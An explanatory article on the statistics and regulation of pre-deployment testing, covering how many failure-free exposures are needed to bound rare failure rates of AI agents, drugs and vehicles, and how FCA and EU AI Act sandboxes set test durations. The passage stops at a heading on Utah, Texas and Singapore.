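# How long supervised pre-deployment testing must run to detect rare failures of AI systems

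## What a supervised test is and what its length has to achieve

A supervised pre-deployment test is a limited period in which a system runs under human or regulatory oversight before its general release. Drug companies run such tests on patients, vehicle makers on public roads, financial firms on small groups of customers, and AI developers on models they are about to launch. The test is meant to find failures while few people depend on the system, and to estimate how often it will fail once many do. Common failures turn up quickly. A rare failure happens so seldom that a test of ordinary size will probably not show it, so a system can pass with a clean record and still cause harm many times in ordinary use. The length needed to guard against this depends partly on how many uses the test must observe and partly on how long failures take to appear.

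### Four kinds of supervised test

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets a firm test a new product for a limited time under agreed safeguards. According to *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched the first one for financial technology in May 2016, and neither academics nor regulators seem to have settled on a definition. The firm first agrees a testing plan with the regulator. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* lists what the plan contains: a timeline, measures of success, a limit on customers or transactions, customer safeguards, a risk assessment and an exit strategy. A firm that needs a licence gets a restricted one, which typically limits the number or type of customers, according to a 2022 FCA brochure. The firm then runs a real service with a small number of real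 customers, and the regulator's sandbox team monitors the test closely. The test normally ends when its allotted time runs out, after about six months. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the firm then submits a final report and, if the test succeeded, can apply to remove the restrictions.

The FCA now does something similar specifically for AI. *UK Regulator FCA Launches Supervised AI Trials for Banks*, from PYMNTS, describes its AI Live Testing programme, which lets financial firms run AI tools in live markets while the regulator and a technical partner, Advai, monitor performance, risks and the effect on consumers.

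In the European Union, the arrangement is part of the AI Act. The Act's definition of an AI sandbox covers developing, training and validating a system as well as testing it, so not all time in a sandbox is testing time (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, 2026). Under Article 57 of the Act, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, the provider and a national authority agree a sandbox plan, and the authority supervises and writes an exit report at the end. The authority can also suspend the testing, temporarily or permanently, if nothing effective can mitigate a significant risk. In December 2026, member states agreed common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, which also call for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

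Clinical trials have more elaborate supervision. A sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, organises the trial, and doctors treat the participants and report what happens to them. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) requires that the people who monitor a trial site take no part in the clinical work there. The sponsor may also set up an independent committee that periodically reviews the accumulating data and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. A written protocol states the planned number of participants, the reason for that number, the length of each period including follow-up, and the stopping rules. A trial therefore ends when it reaches its planned size and length, or earlier if the sponsor stops it under the protocol's rules or on the committee's recommendation.

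In a safety-driver programme, an automated vehicle drives on public roads with a person on board who supervises the trip and can take over. California requires manufacturers to test this way first, then without a driver, before applying for commercial deployment. The state supervises manufacturers through permits and data reports. It sets the minimum amount of testing in miles, so a company with more cars on the road can reach it sooner. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light-duty vehicles and 500,000 for heavy-duty ones.

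An AI evaluator's test window is usually looser. Before release, the developer gives access to a model to its own testers, to an outside company or to a government institute. These evaluators set the model tasks, often in a closed computer environment, try to provoke behaviour that the developer wants to prevent, and score the results by hand or with software. Customers generally don't take part. The window closes when the agreed access runs out or the release date arrives, regardless of how many runs the evaluators have collected.

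### Exposure, failure rate and operational profile

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, such as paying invoices and updating customer records. Suppose an agent will handle 10 million tasks a day after release and, on average, will fail harmfully once per million tasks, for example by paying a stranger or deleting records that nobody can restore. It will then cause ten harmful failures a day, or about one every two and a half hours. Before release, the developer has enough staff to supervise 20,000 tasks a day, which is as many as the released agent will handle in just under three minutes.

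Each task is an exposure, one unit of use in which a failure could occur. In other fields the unit is a patient, a mile or a flight hour. The failure rate, *p*, is the probability of a defined failure per exposure. For the agent, *p* is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶. The expected number of failures is *p* times the number of exposures, so the ten failures a day are 10⁻⁶ × 10,000,000 daily tasks.

A failure rate means little without its unit. Suppose that an agent fails about once in a million tasks, that each task consists of 50 actions, and that a typical user sets 20 tasks a day. The agent then fails about once in 50 million actions, or once in 50,000 user-days. All three figures describe the same risk, because the number of exposures changes along with the rate. But a reader who compares one product's rate per action with another's rate per user-day will be badly misled.

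Someone has to decide before the test what will count as a failure, and the supervisors have to notice failures when they happen, because any they miss will be counted as successes. Clinical trials have a way to handle borderline cases. Under the European Medicines Agency's good-practice guideline, a sponsor can appoint a committee to judge whether the events that doctors report meet the protocol's criteria. Committee members should typically not know which treatment the patient received.

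The failure rate also depends on what people use the system for. An operational profile is the mix of situations that a system meets in real use, with their frequencies. If situation *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all exposures and the system fails in it with probability *pᵢ*, the overall rate is the weighted sum

*p* = *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + *w₃p₃* + …

All of the agent's harmful failures might come from a single kind of task, such as invoices from suppliers that have just changed their bank details. If these are one task in 10,000 and the agent mishandles one in a hundred of them, the overall rate of harmful failures is 0.0001 × 0.01, which is again one in a million. A supervised day that follows the real mix of tasks will contain about two such invoices. A test set assembled from tidy, typical invoices may contain none, in which case a year of testing would reveal nothing about these failures.

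Engineers meet the same difficulty with machines. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the assurance company DNV gives the example of a car following another car. At most combinations of speed and distance nothing much happens, but near the edge of safe operation, sudden braking by the car in front would cause a collision. Nearly all random tests under normal conditions take place away from that edge. Testers can concentrate on the dangerous region instead, but they must then correct for that focus before they quote a rate for normal driving. DNV notes that any such rate depends on certain conditions, one of which is that the testers assumed the right operating distribution.

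Restrictions that protect people during a test can distort the profile. A firm in a regulatory sandbox that may serve only experienced investors learns little about how beginners will use its product. California's vehicle rules partly address this problem by tying the evidence to the conditions of use. Inside Global Tech explains that a manufacturer needs a permit modification, which brings additional mileage requirements, if it makes any of seven specified changes, such as to the level of automation or the days of operation.

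### Three questions about the length of a test

"Is the test long enough?" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

Detecting a rare failure can mean seeing it at least once during the test. The chance of that depends on the true failure rate and the number of exposures. A developer with this goal wants a failure to examine, because even one may reveal a fault that engineers can repair. Drug regulators think this way when they compare the phases of clinical research. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that earlier studies may have missed less common side effects, and that Phase 3 trials are more likely to show rare or long-term ones because they are larger and last longer.

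It can also mean how low a failure rate the test has proved if it ends with no failure. A failure-free test gives an upper bound, a figure that the true rate probably does not exceed, but never proves that the rate is zero. *Population Exposure* (1995), a European Medicines Agency guideline on drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, states that if 100 patients take a drug for a year and none has a serious adverse event, there is reasonable assurance that the true one-year incidence is no greater than 3%. (This follows the rule of three, by which the 95% upper bound after *n* independent failure-free exposures is about 3/*n*.) A drug that seriously harmed one patient in a hundred every year would still have a better than one in three chance of completing such a test without a serious adverse event.

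The same arithmetic answers both questions, but a tester looking for a fault hopes to see a failure, while a developer trying to prove a low failure rate needs to see none. Suppose a regulator tolerates one harmful failure per million tasks and requires a failure-free test long enough to show with 95% confidence that the agent's rate is no higher. An agent whose true rate is exactly one per million will nearly always fail, because a failure is very likely over that many tasks. To have a good chance of passing, an agent needs a true rate well below the limit.

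Neither result settles whether the rate is acceptable in use. For this agent, one failure per million tasks is the same rate as ten failures a day, though the first sounds very low and the second rather high. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how bad each failure is, whether anyone can reverse it, how much good the system does and what the alternative would be. If clerks doing the same work made an equally harmful mistake once in 10,000 tasks, they would make a thousand a day, and the agent would be a large improvement. But ten failures a day would be intolerable if each one leaked the medical records of thousands of people, however badly the clerks performed.

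The drug guideline makes this dependence on benefit explicit. Regulators may need a larger safety database when a drug's benefit is small, or when only some of the people who take it will benefit, as with certain preventive treatments for healthy people. Under the guideline, trials before approval need not characterise adverse events that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. That threshold is a decision about what to tolerate and doesn't follow from the statistics.

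EU law likewise separates the end of a test from the decision to release. The recitals to the European Commission's implementing regulation on AI sandboxes, available in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), state that leaving a sandbox is not an approval to put the system on the market and creates no presumption that it conforms to the law. The exit report is evidence that other bodies should take into account. The FCA's default standards call for a test long enough to produce "statistically relevant data", and mention three to six months as a duration that most stakeholders at an FCA event thought appropriate. They name no failure rate that the data should be able to reveal or rule out, and without such a rate, nobody can work out whether six months is long enough.

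### What calendar time contributes

The duration of a test matters in two ways. The more obvious is that collecting exposures takes time. If a test needs a certain number of tasks and the supervisors can handle a fixed number each day, dividing the first number by the second gives the number of days required. With more money, a developer can hire more supervisors and finish the same amount of testing sooner, just as a carmaker can put more vehicles on the road or a drug company can recruit at more hospitals.

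Duration also matters in its own right when a failure takes time to develop. According to the European Medicines Agency's exposure guideline, most adverse drug events first occur within the first few months of treatment, but some may grow more frequent or severe with time, and some serious ones may appear only after more than six months. The guideline therefore anticipates about 1,500 people treated in all, including those with only short exposure, with usually 300 to 600 treated for six months and at least 100 for a year. One hundred patients treated for a year contribute the same 1,200 patient-months as 1,200 patients treated for one month each, but only the first group could reveal a harm that begins in the eighth month.

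AI systems can have slow failures as well. An agent that keeps notes from one week to the next may build on an early mistake until the accumulated error does damage. In other cases, the failure is immediate but the evidence takes time to appear. For example, a scoring model may approve a loan it should have refused, and nobody finds out until the borrower stops paying. Running thousands of fresh conversations in parallel will not expose the agent's problem, and scoring more loans will not make the first default arrive on the first day, so supervisors have to keep watching over time.

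A simple formula holds both roles. Let *n* be the number of exposures that the test needs, *r* the number that can start each day under supervision, and *L* the number of days for which somebody must follow each one. The last result then arrives after about

*n*/*r* + *L* days.

Adding staff, vehicles or computers raises *r* and so reduces *n*/*r*, but it doesn't change *L*. *L* accounts for most of the test's length when a drug may cause harm only in its second year, and it is practically zero when a fault is visible as soon as it occurs.

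The simplest version of the invoice-paying agent belongs at that end of the range. In this version, harmful failures show at once, the supervisors recognise every one, tasks are independent, and the test tasks follow the same operational profile as the real ones. The agent also stays unchanged and behaves under supervision exactly as it will after release. These assumptions are generous, and real AI systems break several of them. If they all hold, *r* is 20,000 tasks a day, *L* is zero, and the length of the test depends only on *n*.

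## How many failure-free trials are needed

For the invoice-paying agent, *n* comes from a short calculation. If each task has a probability *p* of ending in a harmful failure, it has a probability 1 − *p* of going well. When tasks are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that all *n* tasks go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is what remains:

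1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million, a day of supervised testing at 20,000 tasks per day has a 2% chance of showing a harmful failure. Two weeks have a 24% chance, and 50 days, or a million tasks, have a 63% chance. A million tasks contain one failure on average, but the chance of seeing any is only 63% because some runs of a million contain two or three failures and more than a third contain none.

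To have a 95% chance of detection, the tester sets the chance of seeing nothing to 5% and solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. The agent therefore needs 3 million supervised tasks, which take 150 days.

### From detection to an upper bound

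The same equation gives an upper bound on *p* when *p* is unknown. Suppose the 150 days pass without a harmful failure. An agent that fails once per million tasks would achieve this only 5% of the time, and an agent with a higher failure rate would achieve it even less often. One failure per million tasks is therefore the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate. Applying the same reasoning to any number of failure-free exposures gives the rule of three.

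Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without a death or complication, for series of more than 30 patients. After ten such operations, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. After a hundred, the bounds are 3% and 2.95%.

A record without failures can be weak evidence that failures are rare. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example about the contrast dye that radiologists inject before a scan. An old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors then give a new dye to 167 patients, and none reacts. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the new dye's reaction rate is 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known rate. Doctors would need about 2,000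 patients without a reaction to lower the bound to the old dye's 0.15%.

Many AI safety tests are about this small. A common method is to send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and count how often it complies. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that complies with one in a thousand requests has a 73% chance of refusing all 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT set. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight sets the paper reviews. The largest has 2,100, and a model that refuses all of them could still comply with up to one in 701 requests at the same confidence level. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to rule out a rate of one in a hundred.

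Published bounds sometimes differ slightly for the same data. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the rate of safety aborts after a 100-episode robot-skills exam with none, while the rule of three gives 3%. The higher figure comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When no failure has occurred, the lower end is zero anyway, so a one-sided bound makes better use of the data.

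### What 95% confidence means

The 95% is how often such intervals, computed from very many studies, would contain the true value if all the assumptions behind them were correct (Greenland et al., 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). So if a regulator ran the 150-day test on many agents with failure rates above one per million, no more than 5% of them would pass.

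The probability that an agent that passes is below the limit depends on which agents enter the test as well as on the test itself, so it need not be 95%. Suppose 1,000 agents enter. Ten fail once per 10 million tasks, and the other 990 are slightly over the limit, at 1.1 failures per million. About seven of the ten good agents and about 37 of the others will complete 3 million tasks without a failure. Most of the agents that pass are over the limit, even though the test stopped 96% of the bad ones.

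An assessor who wants the probability that this particular agent is safe must therefore combine the test result with prior evidence about how reliable it is likely to be. People often mistake the bound for that probability. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including experienced and highly educated people.

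The 5% chance of error accounts only for an unlucky draw of tasks, not for mistakes in the set-up. If the supervisors overlook failures or the tasks are too easy, the true failure rate can exceed the bound by any amount.

### Test sizes, and the price of allowing a failure

A failure-free requirement is strict. An agent whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit still has a 26% chance of a harmful failure during the 150 days. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a rate of about 1/58 of the limit. A tester can make the requirement less strict by allowing one or two failures and running a longer test. The chance of at most one failure is about e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*), and setting it to 5% gives *n* ≈ 4.7/*p*. With two failures allowed, *n* is about 6.3/*p*. At 99% confidence, *n* is about 4.6/*p* with no failures allowed, 6.6/*p* with one and 8.4/*p* with two.

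| Failure rate to rule out | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | Up to one, 95% | Up to two, 95% | Time for "no failures, 95%" at 20,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 150 days |
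| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million | 63 million | 4 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million | 630 million | 41 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 410 years |

The number of trials needed depends far more on the failure rate being tested for than on the confidence level. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more trials, while testing for a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many.

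The agent whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time under the failure-free rule. It passes 92% of the time in a 237-day test that allows one failure, and 97% of the time in a 315-day test that allows two. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing in each case. The extra months mainly reduce the developer's risk that a good agent fails by chance.

The robot exam in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* had this problem. A skill needed 95 successes in 100 episodes and no safety aborts. Five of the twelve skill-building campaigns that reached the success threshold failed because of aborts alone. When the researchers re-tested the four campaigns closest to passing on 300 new layouts, one that had failed because of a single abort had an abort rate of essentially zero. The no-abort rule can also lead to the opposite mistake, since a skill that aborts in 1% of episodes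 has a 37% chance of passing it.

The developer of the invoice agent might want to show something much stronger than a rate below one per million, such as an expected number of harmful failures below one in the agent's first year. At 10 million tasks a day, the agent would do 3.65 billion tasks that year, so the failure rate would have to be below one in 3.65 billion. By the rule of three, showing this requires about 11 billion failure-free tasks, which would take 1,500 years to test at 20,000 a day.

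The released agent works 500 times as fast as the supervisors, and the rule of three adds a factor of three. To show that the agent can be expected to fail at most once in a given period, a test at the supervisors' pace must therefore last 1,500 times as long as that period. Even if the developer hired enough people to supervise tasks as fast as the released agent will perform them, it would have to test for three years to cover one year of use. An agent with one expected failure a year would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in that year.

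### Stopping early

A fixed test can run for months after the answer is fairly clear, but stopping whenever the results look convincing raises the chance of wrongly passing an agent. Suppose the developer plans 3 million failure-free tasks and sees one failure. It extends the test to 4.7 million tasks, the right length for one allowed failure, and after a second failure it extends the test again to 6.3 million. Each plan alone has a 5% chance of passing an agent whose failure rate is at the limit, but together they pass it about 9% of the time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) warns AI evaluators about this habit, which statisticians call peeking, because it invalidates ordinary confidence intervals.

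The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a look after every result. The sequential probability ratio test compares two specific failure rates, a good one, *p*₀, and an unacceptable one, *p*₁. After *n* tasks with *k* failures, the tester computes how much more probable the results are under the bad rate than under the good one:

(*p*₁/*p*₀)ᵏ × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each success lowers this ratio slightly and each failure raises it a lot. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the tester chooses two limits in advance and keeps testing until the ratio reaches one of them, accepting the system at the lower limit and rejecting it at the upper one. If the tester tolerates a chance α of rejecting a good system and β of accepting a bad one, the limits are about β/(1 − α) and (1 − β)/α. If both chances are 5%, the limits are about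 1/19 and 19.

Suppose the agent's good rate is one failure per 10 million tasks and its bad rate is one per million. With no failures, the ratio falls to 1/19 after 3.3 million tasks, and the agent passes on day 164. Each failure multiplies the ratio by ten, which takes another 128 failure-free days to offset. Two failures in the first 92 days end the test with a rejection.

The sequential test takes about 208 days on average for an agent at the good rate and 124 days for one at the bad rate. A fixed test with nearly the same error rates takes 315 days and allows two failures. A sensible tester would stop the fixed test at the third failure, which removes much of the difference for bad agents. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average at either of the two chosen rates. The average saving is 50% or more in many cases,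 according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. However, a system whose true rate lies between the two can take longer to test than it would under a fixed test. In this example the average stays below 315 days even for such a system, but a single run can last much longer.

Sequential testing cannot bring a pass forward by much when failures are rare. However good the agent is, the ratio falls only as fast as failure-free tasks accumulate, so the earliest possible pass is on day 164, two weeks later than under the simple failure-free rule. AI evaluators have reported larger savings, but for a different kind of question. Arviv and colleagues cut the work of scoring 206 vision-language models by 80%, but they were estimating average scores to within 2.5 percentage points, an error that would hide a failure rate of one in a million. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which presents a stopping method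 for language-model evaluations, addresses the risk that a test ends before a rare but important event appears. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the method's software multiplies the measured uncertainty by five before applying the stopping rule.

### Life-testing and very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993) described these limits for aviation software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. In life-testing, engineers run copies of a system under real operating conditions and record when they fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114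 years.

Even then the engineers would know little. If they decide after one failure and accept a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, a system ten times worse than required will pass more than half the time. To reduce the worse system's chance of passing to 1% or 2%, they must wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also examine two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it is found and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between its first and sixth repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the remaining faults rarely cause failures, so finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

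The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that the majority agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Engineers would therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system because joint failures are as rare as system failures.

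Butler and Finelli find an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, the test that would take a million years for a flight computer takes 1.3 years. AI agents partly resemble this exception, because a developer can run many copies in parallel and doesn't have to wait for real customers to send invoices. The agent's test takes 150 days because supervisors have to check the results. If computers could check them as fast as the released agent works, the 3 million tasks would take about seven hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an answer is correct, by person or machine, often takes much longer than producing it.

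According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety-related software but states that it is difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

### When tests count for less than one

The rule of three assumes that each exposure is an independent random draw from the operational profile. If the mix of test cases doesn't match that profile, the results can mislead even when the sample is large. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that scores 94% or 86% depending only on the proportions of cats and dogs in the test pictures.

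Draws can also resemble each other too closely. A tester who is short of material may take one invoice and reword it twenty times. If the agent handles the first version correctly, it will probably handle the other nineteen, so they add little evidence. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. When tests come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the design effect is

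1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of tests by it gives the number of independent tests they are worth.

Suppose the 3 million tasks consist of 150,000 original invoices in 20 versions each, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 3 million tasks are worth about 286,000. The upper bound is then one failure in 95,000 tasks instead of one in a million. To restore the original bound with invoices of this kind, the supervisors would have to work for more than four years. A correlation of only 0.05 would still cost nearly half the value of the test. (The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide for a test with no failures.)

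The same thing happens when testers send a model an identical prompt repeatedly to account for random variation in its answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that the estimated failure probability settles after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt and that further samples add progressively less. Repeating one prompt also reveals nothing about how the model responds to prompts that nobody has tried.

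Dependence can have subtler causes. An agent's memory may carry a mistake from one task to the next, or a run of easy invoices may arrive in the same week. Assessors often can't tell how strong such links are, or whether they exist. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model a test as a chain in which each result can depend on the one before. At the extreme, the first result determines all the others. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of showing no failures, whether the test has ten demands or ten million.

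In their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao show how much a small doubt about the independence of tests can matter. Suppose an assessor has seen 100,000 tests without a failure and wants 99% confidence in an upper bound on the failure rate. If the assessor is certain that the tests were independent, the bound is 4.7 failures per 100,000 tests. If the assessor sees a 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated, the bound rises to one failure in ten tests. These figures come from conservative Bayesian inference, a method that combines test results with limited prior beliefs and reports the least favourable conclusion consistent with both.

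Much of that jump comes from the method, which assigns the whole 0.35% to the worst case, a bad system whose tests are perfectly correlated. Few real tests will be like that, but a longer clean record cannot rule the case out, because perfectly correlated tests will all succeed if the first one does. In their model, the assessor's confidence can even fall as successes accumulate, since an implausibly long run suggests that the tests are too easy. A few scattered failures can therefore help eventually by showing that the results are not perfectly correlated, although each failure also requires much more testing. For the invoice agent, an easier precaution is to draw each task separately from real traffic and clear the agent's memory between tasks, unless it will keep that memory once deployed.

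### Estimating what the test has not yet shown

So far every harmful failure has counted the same. In practice, supervisors also record minor failures and sort them into kinds, such as a misread date, a duplicate payment or a wrong currency. They can use these records to estimate whether there are kinds they have not yet seen. The list is probably close to complete if most kinds have occurred many times, but probably missing some if many have occurred only once.

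Alan Turing and his colleague Irving J. Good made this idea exact while working at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate of the chance that the next exposure shows a new kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / *n*

The estimate works because its average value is close to the average chance that the next exposure brings an unseen kind. If kind *j* has probability *pⱼ* per exposure, the chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* exposures is *n* × *pⱼ* × (1 − *pⱼ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives the estimate's average value, the sum of *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the next exposure brings an unseen kind is, on average, the sum of *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*)ⁿ, which has one more factor of (1 − *pⱼ*) in each term. The estimate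 is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/*n*.

Suppose that after 3 million tasks the supervisors have recorded many minor failures, including twelve kinds that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next task produces a new kind of failure is 12 in 3 million, or four per million. At that rate, there would be about 40 failures of previously unseen kinds on the first day after release. The estimate doesn't show how serious they will be. It also depends on how supervisors sort failures, because dividing them into finer categories will produce more kinds that occurred once.

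With only twelve kinds seen once, the estimate could easily be off by half. Guarantees that hold for every possible mix of kinds are far weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites an error bound of 1/*n* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*n*), which holds with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For 3 million tasks and 95% certainty, the bound is about three in a thousand, some 700 times the estimate itself. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error in the worst case is about 0.61/*n*, which corresponds to a typical error of about one in 2,200 for 3 million tasks. The worst case involves a great many rare kinds, and the error is much smaller when few kinds are seen once, as here.

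Looking further ahead is harder. An extension by Good and Toulmin predicts how many new kinds will appear in a further batch of exposures. If the new batch is *t* times as large as the old one, the prediction is

*t* × (kinds seen once) − *t*² × (kinds seen twice) + *t*³ × (kinds seen three times) − …

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the formula performs well up to *t* = 1 but can become unstable beyond that. The instability arises because the powers of *t* grow with every term once *t* exceeds 1. The agent's 150-day test can therefore support a prediction for the next 3 million tasks, which the released agent will complete in a little over seven hours.

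If a test shows no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero. The rule of three still gives an upper bound, but it treats untested situations like all the others. Supervisors can learn more by sorting the tasks into kinds and applying the same estimate to them. If 3,000 kinds of task came up exactly once in the 3 million, about one task in a thousand after release, or 10,000 a day, will be of a kind that the agent never met in the test. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how much of a machine-learning system's use will fall in situations that the sample either misses or covers too thinly. A kind of task that the agent handled correctly once is hardly better tested than one it never met, because an agent that mishandles half of all such tasks would have an even chance of getting that one right.

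## Test periods set by the calendar: sandboxes in finance and AI law

Regulators usually set the length of a regulatory sandbox in months, limit the number of customers, and accept however many exposures result. They do not base the length on this arithmetic.

### How the FCA came to six months

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took its default test period of three to six months from stakeholders at an event. It wants each test to include enough customers to produce statistically relevant data, but it also promises to strictly limit the size of every test to contain the risk to customers. These aims conflict most when a failure would be serious, because the firm then needs many customers to show that such failures are rare, while the regulator has good reason to limit their number.

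Six months also suited the way the FCA organised its work. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the sandbox admitted firms in cohorts, ran two six-month test periods a year and assigned each firm a case officer. The FCA received 146 applications for the first two cohorts and accepted 50. By October 2017, 41 of those firms had started testing.

In 2021 the FCA began accepting applications year-round, so it no longer has to finish with one cohort before the next arrives. Firms still normally test for around six months, though the FCA says timelines may vary with the nature and complexity of the use case.

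Six months has sometimes been too short even for ordinary purposes. One early participant wanted to show users all their financial products in one place but could not finish connecting its service to the institutions before the test ended. Another promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or else lend 95% of its market value interest-free. For this promise, *L* in the formula *n*/*r* + *L* is 90 days, so in a six-month test only customers who join in about the first three months will reach the deadline before the test ends.

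### Time limits in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has different rules for how long testing may last inside and outside a sandbox. Inside a sandbox, Article 58 sets no fixed number of months but limits participation to a period "appropriate to the complexity and scale of the project", which the national authority may extend.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs real-world tests of high-risk AI systems outside sandboxes. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are those on which the Act places its heaviest duties. A test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The provider can extend it for another six months by notifying the authority beforehand. The authority must approve the testing plan, but the plan generally counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days.

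These six months are a maximum, and the article sets no minimum. A provider that tests for one week complies with the time limit if a week is enough to meet the objectives in its own plan.

Under Article 76 of the EU AI Act, an authority that supervises a real-world test within a sandbox may waive the six-month limit. A provider that needs a longer test therefore has a reason to enter a sandbox, where supervision is also closer.

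The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It kept both time rules but extended the six-month limit to more products. Article 60, which had covered only the sensitive uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, now also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in a further group of products, including cars and aircraft, under national rules that must include the same limit. The Omnibus also gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one national sandbox in operation.

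The Act leaves the detailed rules for running sandboxes to an implementing regulation from the European Commission. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented on a draft in March 2026. The Commission had not adopted the rules in April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, but has since adopted them as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487.

The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) did not set a number of months either. It based the length of participation on the authority's capacity, resources and priorities, on how many of the Act's obligations the project would cover, and on the project's complexity, scale and needs. The sandbox plan had to include an end date, and the two sides could agree to a justified extension no later than 30 days before that date.

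None of these factors is a failure rate. The authority's capacity does not depend on the AI system, so the same system could get a longer test in a country with a well-staffed authority than in one without. The European Parliamentary Research Service expects resources to be uneven and warns that providers might choose less stringent sandboxes.

The Council recommendation that member states agreed on 4 December 2026 has less legal force than the implementing regulation; *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's September proposal for it as non-binding. According to The Brussels Times, the recommendation covers matters such as eligibility, liability, intellectual property, an exit strategy and the evaluation of results. The newspaper's report mentions no minimum or maximum length.

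### Utah, Texas and Singapore

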